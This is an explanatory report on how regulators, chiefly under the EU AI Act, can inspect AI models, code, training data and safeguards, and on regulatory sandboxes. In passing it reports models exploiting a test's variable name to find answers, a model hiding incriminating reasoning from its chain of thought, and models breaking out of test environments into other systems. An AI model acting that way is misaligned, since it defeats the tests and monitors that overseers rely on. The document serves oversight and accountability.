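# How regulators can verify AI safeguards: sandboxes and access to source code, models and training data

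## What there is to inspect, and how much an inspector can be shown

Companies that build large AI models make public claims about how they handled the training data and what they do to keep their models from causing harm. Regulators can check these claims in two broad ways. They can supervise a developer while it builds or tests a system, in a programme called a regulatory sandbox, or they can inspect the company's source code, models, training data and internal test results.

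Developers' claims vary considerably in how much detail they give outsiders. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that its filters kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. It added that an external bug bounty had run for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, roughly a reusable trick for getting past the safeguards. Anthropic also gave two qualifications: the hacking tasks involved no attempt to evade the filters, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial. Developers usually disclose less about training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, has one sentence on the subject, which states that OpenAI used diverse datasets and filtered them,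 partly to reduce personal information. An outsider can't tell from this which datasets OpenAI used, how the filter works, or how much personal information got through.

### The parts of a deployed system

To build a language model, a developer first gathers training data. This is text, images and code that it collects from the web, licenses, commissions from contractors or generates with other models. A set of programs called the data pipeline removes duplicates and unwanted material. Training code then feeds the remaining data to a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until its predictions improve. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on smaller, chosen datasets, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The learned tendency to refuse is a safeguard, and it is stored in the weights along with everything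 else the model has learned.

The developer wraps the model in more software before offering it to customers. Serving code loads the weights onto servers, receives the user's message, adds a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and connects tools such as web search. Filters check the model's inputs and outputs. Most of these filters are classifiers, separate AI models used only to flag certain content. Monitoring software scans traffic for patterns of abuse, and staff review what it flags and close accounts.

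Much of this can change while the weights stay the same. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list the settings that shape a deployed system's behaviour, including the system prompt, the filters, the rules that route a message to one model or another, the tools, the rate limits and the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm. Relaxing one threshold can make misuse easier. They call the resulting problem configuration drift, where a finding about the system as tested may not hold for the system customers use.

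In June, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. The public got Fable 5, with filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. An inspector who examined only the weights would find no difference between them.

### One harmful request, stage by stage

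Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for help breaking into a hospital's network. If the developer removed hacking material from the training data months earlier, that was the first safeguard. An inspector could examine the filtering code, records of what it removed and perhaps an estimate of what it missed.

When the message arrives, the serving code looks up the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The evidence at this step is the flag on the account, with its date and reason if the system records them.

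The input filter comes next. When a classifier on Fable 5 detects a cybersecurity request, the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice of the switch. This stage can also leave a record of the classifier's score, the threshold in force at the time and which model answered.

If the filter misses a request, the model may still refuse it. Inspectors can use both the reply and the chain of thought, the working text that many current models produce before they answer, as evidence. But the chain of thought doesn't reliably show why the model acted as it did. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the previous model did and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

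If the model complies with a harmful request, a filter on outputs can still block the answer. When the model also uses tools, for instance to run programs, OpenAI has another monitor that reads the chain of thought and the actions in real time and intervenes in severe cases. This monitor looks for the model overstepping its authority rather than for misuse by a malicious user. An inspector would ask for alerts and interruption logs.

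The last safeguards work on stored traffic after the conversation. OpenAI's threat model includes users who split an attack into harmless-looking steps across several sessions and accounts. Software searches for such patterns, and the company then blocks or bans the users. For a limited time, an inspector can examine the stored conversations, reviewers' notes and a list of closed accounts. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and logs every time a person views it. It deletes the traffic after that in almost all cases, so an inspector could read few conversations more than 30 days old.

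The developer holds almost all of this evidence, and it exists only where somebody wrote code to record it. The user sees a reply and, on some systems, a notice.

### Source code and weights

In ordinary software the source code contains the rules, so an inspector who reads a payroll program can work out what it will deduct from a given salary. A learned system computes its output as *y* = *f*(*x*, *θ*), where *x* is the user's message and *θ* stands for the weights. The source code specifies *f*, the network's architecture, and the procedure that searches for values of *θ* that fit the training data, but it does not contain *θ*. The same code run on different data produces a model that behaves differently, so the training code shows how a model learned but very little about what it learned. Opening the file of weights does not fill this gap, because the file is an enormous array of unlabelled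 numbers, which researchers have to study by experiment.

Google made a version of this point in 2021, while lobbying on the draft of the EU's AI Act. It wrote that there would always be "better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, quote the remark and call it unsubstantiated. They argue for access to code on fairly practical grounds. Fine-tuning a model for a test takes carefully configured code that a developer may have spent weeks getting right, and an auditor who can use that code doesn't have to start from scratch.

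Google's remark concerns performance, but regulators often want to know about other things, and code is good evidence about everything that surrounds the weights. It shows which messages reach a filter, which bypass it, and what the system does when the filter fails to respond in time. It does not show how well the filter recognises dangerous requests, because the filter's judgement is mostly learned. Logging code shows which events the system records. Code in the data pipeline shows which sources the developer excluded and which rule was meant to remove personal information, although only the data can show whether the rule worked.

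Reading the source code can also reveal some of the ways a system behaves differently under test. A program could recognise an inspector's account and apply stricter filters to it, and someone reading the serving code could find the lines that do this. A model can also learn to recognise a test by itself, which the code would not reveal. A test's own source code can also give the model clues to the answer. OpenAI retired a biology test in which the model had to pick which of five candidate protein designs would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out the answer from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading transcripts of the runs, because the scores alone would not have shown it.

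Source code is useful as evidence only if the inspector also knows that it is the code running on the servers. The same is true of the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures drawn from a model's outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers get.

### Levels of access

An inspector can start with published documents, which anyone can read. They record the developer's claims, which gives the inspector something definite to check. They also leave a lot out. OpenAI says the safeguards chapter of its Astra card summarizes an internal report, and that further details from the report might help attackers. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

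Black-box access is permission to send inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard it as the minimum for any audit. The outputs indisputably come from the system, the same test works on systems built very differently, and the company need not reveal its algorithm or data. They accept that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit and point out that it prevents an inspector from studying the filters separately. If the hospital request is refused, the inspector cannot reliably tell which layer stopped it. Brundage and colleagues also report that companies update models during an evaluation, or substitute weaker versions when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluators.

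Inspectors can test the layers of safeguards separately if the developer disables the classifiers or supplies a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, still count this as black-box access, because the inspector sees only inputs and outputs. With a helpful-only model, inspectors can learn whether a model is capable of tasks that the finished product refuses. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on running influence campaigns, the fully trained model refused the tasks, while the helpful-only version tried them and fell well short of running such an operation by itself. Outsiders sometimes get this access too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra in a helpful-only version and in two configurations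 with safeguards on.

With white-box access, an inspector can examine or alter a model's weights and internal computations. Casper and colleagues describe three uses for this access. The inspector can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. The inspector can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed but did not remove. Finally, the inspector can look for information inside the model. For example, a model might tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. If a classifier trained on the model's internal states cannot distinguish the two groups of users, that is stronger evidence against this behaviour than sample conversations can provide. Casper and colleagues add that these methods are imperfect and still under development.

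"Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, and can include, for example, the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the inspector's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone what an evaluator could do.

An inspector can be given development records without access to the model itself. These records include training data, code, logs, internal test results and documents about how the company made the model and runs it. With them, an inspector can design more targeted tests, trace a fault to the decision that caused it, and compare a public claim with what staff wrote at the time. How useful the records are depends on how fully the company discloses them, and Charnock and colleagues propose three grades of disclosure.

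| | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics and sources left out; risky topics left in | Share of risky material; estimate of how much passed the filters | Full breakdown; filtering rules; controlled searches of the data |
| Deployment settings | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool configurations; settings for generating text | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
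| Internal tests | The company's statements about its results | Methods, sample sizes, margins of error | Full reports; transcripts of attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards | List of measures; known weaknesses | Filter thresholds, design and error rates | Direct use of the filters; the data that taught the model to refuse |

The minimal grade can provide very little information. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

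Inspectors can learn what the records leave out by interviewing staff and spending time on site. Brundage and colleagues include conversations with the employees who run a process, attendance at meetings, and walkthroughs, in which the inspector follows a piece of work from start to finish. For example, an inspector could ask for last Tuesday's flagged accounts, watch a reviewer deal with them, and might find that nobody uses the written escalation procedure.

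Few outsiders had got far along this range by January 2026, and most evaluators had only black-box access. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of consisted of queries, some internal documents, chains of thought, helpful-only models, private assurances from the company and a single staff interview. Evaluators also had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They note that the EU's code of practice for such models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

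### Tests, audits and the two kinds of sandbox

A test gives a system inputs and measures its outputs. An audit is broader, because a qualified person examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims against set criteria, using tests as one of several sources of evidence. A test can show whether a filter catches a given list of hacking requests, but checking whether that filter was running for every customer in March requires an audit. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, external auditors hired by the company, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, whom the company does not hire. Others use "third-party" for any independent auditor, including one the company pays.

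Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. At the lowest, a team spends a few weeks or months querying one system and takes the company's word for most of the rest, so it could not detect deliberate concealment. At the second, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff across departments. They can then catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, though probably not a sophisticated fraud. The top two levels require years of continuous access and are meant to rule out deception. Brundage and colleagues judged the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time of writing.

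The word "sandbox" has two unrelated meanings in this field. Engineers use it for a sealed computer system in which they can test a model without affecting the outside world. OpenAI uses it this way when it reports that Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra's hacking skills in "sandboxed environments without public internet access". Developers routinely use such systems with no regulator present. In law, a regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a developer builds or tests a system under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from fines. The programme may not involve a sealed computer system.

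## What the law lets regulators demand, and what they have asked for

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and was amended in July 2026, has the most detailed rules on inspecting AI. It treats high-risk systems separately from general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are those used in a listed sensitive area, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. National authorities supervise most of them. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on their developers. Inspectors have quite different rights in the two cases. For example, their right to see training data is clearer for a hiring tool than for the models behind ChatGPT.

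### High-risk systems

Suppose a national authority suspects that a program for ranking job applicants gives older women unfairly low scores. The Act's amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, requires the developer to give the authority full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing datasets. (Developers use validation data to adjust a model during development and testing data to measure the finished system.) The authority may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to its task. It can get the data remotely, for example through an API, which lets one program query another. It could then count the older women in the training data and check how past recruiters had rated them.

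Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks that use the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. This order makes sense when the authority suspects bias, because the code of a learned system contains little of what the system has learned. It makes less sense for some other requirements, such as the requirement that high-risk systems log events automatically, because reading the logging code may be the quickest way to find out what a system logs. The authority would still have to start with the documents, but it could argue fairly early that they are insufficient.

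Article 74 doesn't mention weights. To get them, an authority would have to rely on its general powers under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which covers products from toys to lifts and lets authorities demand technical information about them. The regulation also lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections, and buy a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. Article 74 lets them use both of these powers remotely. Cover identities could be quite useful with AI, because a developer can't apply stricter filters to an inspector's account without knowing which account it is.

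These rights will matter little until the high-risk duties begin. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the December 2027 date for one of these duties, the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that some organisations must complete before using a listed system. Until the duties apply, an authority has no binding high-risk requirements to check a system against, so it can hardly show that it needs the source code for that purpose. Before then, a developer can still volunteer to work with an authority in a regulatory sandbox under Article 57.

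### General-purpose models: from a letter to a fine

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

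Enforcement normally begins with a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and must warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that claims to use a filter it never switched on can therefore be fined for the false claim alone. But at this stage the AI Office has only the company's account, and may be unable to tell that the filter was off.

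Article 92, as published on the European Commission's website, lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it, and it doesn't have to exhaust its written questions first. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before requesting access. The Commission can then ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

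The rules here are nearly the reverse of those for high-risk systems. Article 92 names source code and doesn't require other methods to have failed first, but it doesn't name training data. The AI Office can ask about data under Article 91, and the technical documentation must describe where the data came from and how the developer selected it. It is less clear whether the Office can demand the datasets themselves. It could argue that they are information it needs to assess compliance. A developer could reply that legislators included an express right to datasets in Article 74 but not in Article 92. I expect this argument to arise first over copyright, because a summary of the data often can't show whether a particular work is in it.

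After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask a developer to meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The developer can offer commitments of its own, which the Commission may make binding.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act's duties, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a serious breach to hide might therefore decide that refusing access risks no larger a fine than granting it, although a refusal would also make the Commission more likely to act against the model itself.

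### What an access decision can require

The Act leaves "appropriate technical means" rather vague. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, supplies the details. Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. These requirements matter because an evaluation can involve many thousands of queries, and a provider could easily obstruct it with a slow connection.

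The regulation lists forms of access that go far beyond an API: internal access, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer grants its own employees, and for more. This is much more access than any outside evaluator had been given by January 2026, as far as Brundage and colleagues knew.

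The AI Office could use the weights to run white-box tests, and access to the hosting infrastructure to check whether the filters described in a company's safety document run in front of the model that customers use. The regulation doesn't define "system state", but the term could plausibly cover the system prompt, stored memory and filter settings. An inspector able to change these could test each safeguard separately.

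The reference to employees may be the most useful part, because a developer will struggle to argue that a form of access is technically impossible if its own engineers use it every day. The developer could still object that only a handful of trusted people have that access. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. These might include rate limits, or automatic bans on accounts used to ask repeatedly about nerve agents.

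The Commission may require a developer to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that can read the test questions can work out what the inspectors suspect, and could train the model on similar questions before they return. But disabling these logs could make theft harder to detect, since they show who has accessed the weights and a thief could use an inspector's account. The regulation doesn't specify how to keep such records for security while hiding them from the developer.

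The European Commission can also arrange to receive information through an API in real time or close to it. It sets the method and duration, and may first invite the developer to propose alternatives. The AI Office could then track, for example, how often a filter triggers over several weeks, which would help it notice configuration drift.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts they have had with the developer being evaluated, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban on past contracts would probably have excluded many people with relevant experience, since evaluators have mostly gained it by working with developers. Experts must declare their interests, protect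 confidential information and maintain security protocols. The developer can object to an expert's appointment, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

The Commission can request information and access before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, it can also order interim measures at that stage, such as keeping a model off the market while it investigates. These measures require a prima facie finding of an infringement, based on an initial view of the evidence, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

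Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the Commission's file, but the most sensitive documents go only to named outside lawyers and experts. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for access, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

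### Products built on a developer's own model

Many of a chat assistant's safeguards sit outside the model, so it matters who supervises the whole product. One of the July amendments, marked on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, gives the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It gives the office the same competence over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

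For ChatGPT, this means one regulator can examine the model and the product together. Article 75a sets out the AI Office's powers over such systems. Article 75 indicates their extent by providing for inspections on a member state's territory and for decisions to restrict, withdraw or recall a system. National authorities must help with the inspections. The Office is also responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, and it must delegate the checks to approved testing bodies at the developer's expense.

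However, the new powers don't create new duties. An ordinary chat assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, so most of the Act's requirements for the product concern prohibited uses and transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The duty to reduce systemic risks still comes from the rules on models, so an inspector checking whether the assistant helps hackers would probably rely on Article 92.

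National authorities still supervise systems that one company builds on another company's model, such as a hiring tool that runs on a model from OpenAI. If an authority can't finish its investigation because it can't get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If an authority suspects a breach in a product that the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

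### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, gives the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

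Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies protect their models, physically and against hacking, from theft by people or an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The questions are sensible, but they all rely on companies to describe their own practices.

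Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received these requests. She said others had not received them because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they were among the recipients. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but notes that the Commission had published no full list.

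The Commission also used its new powers to ask more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law, partly to obtain summaries of training data that the law already required companies to publish. It chose developers that had not published a summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. Euractiv reports that many of the published summaries contained little detail.

If a company doesn't answer the Commission's first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

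In October the Commission sent requests specifically to OpenAI and Anthropic, after models from both companies had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient, according to a press report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

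These questions are harder to answer with generalities than the August ones. A company that leaves an incident off the list makes a specific false statement, which a log or a whistleblower could later expose. But the AI Office can't confirm that a list is complete without the records of the test runs, or somebody with access to them.

The Commission has not yet used Article 92 to demand access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and there is no public sign that it has done so with any other developer. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The same article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Proceedings could lead to a fine, but would not in themselves give the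 AI Office access to a model.

Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter described by Uuk, they ask it to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Staffing is one practical limit. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

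### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The incidents happened during tests inside the companies, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Huxiu argues that these provisions together leave a gap, because the duties to test a model, secure it and report incidents seem to depend on its being on the market. A dangerous model that a company never meant to release might therefore be subject to none of them. Constantin reports that lawyers raised the same objection in October.

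The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. An accidental escape in which a model breaks into another company's servers doesn't fit that definition very well, even though the model has reached the real world.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a company with a powerful model on the EU market must also address the risks of building and testing that model. The argument is weaker if the escaped model was a separate one that the company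 never released.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even unreleased models that companies keep in-house. The Act's preamble offers some support, suggesting that a company's own model is exempt from the duties when used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial product might not qualify for this exemption, but a prototype that runs for a week in an evaluation probably would.

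*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report its incident under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty to report. The EU's position, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), is that regulators already have the tools they need. The courts have not yet had a chance to decide. If they take the narrow view, the AI Office could inspect a model in great depth once it is on sale, but might have little right to see it in the months before, when the company decides which safeguards the model needs.

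### The United States, Britain and China

The US federal government has no general statutory right to inspect advanced AI models, and its August 2026 testing framework is voluntary. An executive order, such as Executive Order 14409, can direct federal agencies and draw on powers that Congress has already granted, but it can't create a new right to enter a company or read its code. However, the Federal Trade Commission can use its existing powers to demand internal documents from a company it suspects of deceiving consumers, and false claims about data or safeguards could count as deception.

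California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It gives no agency a standing right to test a model or examine its weights. The attorney general could seek internal records in an investigation or lawsuit, but would normally need some reason to suspect a breach.

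New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. State laws can apply earlier in development than the EU's definitions seem to. Huxiu notes that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model towards its threshold, and that development itself can trigger an Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties still arise at deployment.

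Britain's AI Security Institute tests models under agreements with their developers and has no statutory power to demand access. It has still examined many leading models, often before release. But the developer decides what access it gets and for how long, so the institute could not have insisted on more than the few days it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

China requires much more before launch. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a public service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. During an inspection, the developer must explain how its algorithm works, its labelling rules, and the source, scale and type of its training data. It must also provide technical and data support. Filings typically include the company's own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

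The technical requirements that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 show what such an assessment involves. A developer had to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. These tests of data and safeguards were unusually concrete, though the developer could run them itself or hire someone to do so. Much of the list of unacceptable content concerned politics, so a good score was only weak evidence that a model would refuse to help a hacker.

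## The case for regulatory sandboxes, and their record

Most of the powers in the EU's AI Act start with a demand from the regulator, and a developer that could be fined has good reason to answer narrowly. Developers apply to join a regulatory sandbox, which supporters think gives regulators fuller information. A company that wants help with an awkward legal question has to describe its data and doubts in some detail, and it can be more candid if the regulator has promised not to fine it.

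Supporters also argue that sandboxes reveal problems while they are easier to fix. One stated aim of the sandbox run by Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, is to help companies find weaknesses early. A developer that learns in the second month that it has no right to use a dataset can look for another one, but one that learns this after release may have to retrain the model. Datatilsynet also wants its own staff to learn how AI products work, so that they can write guidance for companies that never took part.

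Regulatory sandboxes come from finance, where Britain opened the first one in 2016. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin writes that sandboxes should give consumers safer products. She also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

### A hiring tool in an EU sandbox

A start-up building a program to rank job applicants may want to know whether the program will comply with the EU AI Act. Article 57 lets the start-up develop and test it under an authority's supervision before putting it on sale. Many of the practical details come from the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) and could still change.

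Under the draft, the start-up can apply if its tool isn't yet on sale or is about to change substantially. The authority has three months to decide. Its criteria include how much others could learn from the project, how innovative the tool is, and whether the proposal is mature and economically viable. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) objected that authorities may find it impossible to judge economic viability.

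The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It sets an end date, lists the legal requirements the project will cover and describes how the start-up will manage the risks of testing. The plan largely determines what the authority will find out. If it covers bias in the training data but leaves out logging, the authority may finish the project without knowing whether the tool keeps proper logs. The authority can ask for more information if it needs it to supervise the project. But neither Article 57 nor the draft mentions source code or weights, so an authority that expects to need them should include access to them in the plan.

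A hiring tool learns from CVs and past hiring decisions, which are personal data, so the data protection authority also has to be involved. Article 59 of the Act allows personal data to be reused in a sandbox, but only for certain systems in the public interest, and a commercial hiring tool probably wouldn't qualify. The EDPS wants the rules to state clearly that other participants still need a legal basis under ordinary data protection law.

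Testing can start with stored applications and move on to real employers. If the tests show that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which lowers the scores of many mothers, the start-up has to reduce the problem. If it can't, the authority may suspend the testing or end the start-up's participation, and must inform the AI Office.

When the project ends, the draft gives the authority two months to write an exit report on what the participants did and learned. The start-up can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before going on sale. Article 57 requires market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (testing organisations approved by governments) to take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. The developer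 of a hiring tool normally does this assessment itself, so the exit report may be the only outside evidence in the file.

The draft also states that a system isn't presumed to comply with the Act because it has left a sandbox, and that participation isn't an approval to sell it. Developers may still find the report valuable because they have little other guidance. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the EU's standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems by then.

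If the start-up keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaching the AI Act. It gets the same protection under data protection law only if the data protection authority actively supervised the project and gave guidance. It remains liable for damage to others, so a rejected applicant could still sue. Protection from data protection fines probably matters more to the start-up, because the AI Act exempts most testing before release, but data protection law applies from the day the start-up collects its first CV.

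Two provisions weaken the argument that developers will be more open in a sandbox. Article 57 leaves the authorities' supervisory powers intact, and the draft requires the sandbox authority to give inspectors further information about the system if they later ask for it. A start-up that admits to a problem in the sandbox could therefore be asked about it again two years later, though it would at least have a record of having fixed it.

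### Who may read the exit report

Whether anyone else benefits from the project depends partly on who sees the report.

| Reader | Condition |
|---|---|
| The developer | Receives it from the authority |
| Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities | The developer can submit it as evidence; under the draft, inspectors can also ask the sandbox authority for more |
| The Commission and the AI Board | The developer must agree |
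| The public, full report | The developer and the authority must both explicitly agree |
| The public, key findings | Under the draft, the authority may publish findings that aren't confidential |

A developer can therefore withhold an unfavourable report from the public and the Commission. The last row might limit this, but the EDPS found the draft unclear on whether an authority may publish key findings when the developer has refused to publish the report. The draft also treats information as open to disclosure unless the sandbox plan marks it as confidential, so a cautious lawyer would mark much of it as confidential at the start.

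National authorities must report to the AI Office and the AI Board every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned. The Act also requires them to publish these reports, or at least abstracts.

### Late openings and unfinished rules

EU countries originally had until August 2026 to open a sandbox. The July amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk duties begin for hiring tools and other listed uses. A country that waits until the last day to open its sandbox will help very few developers prepare for those duties, since selection alone can take three months.

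The amendments also allow but do not require the AI Office to open its own EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT.

The Commission took comments on its draft rules until 13 January 2026, according to its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*. By early December there was no public sign that it had adopted them. The draft needs some revision because it still gives the old deadline and does not provide for a sandbox run by the AI Office. The amended *Article 58* of the EU AI Act also requires the rules to cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities.

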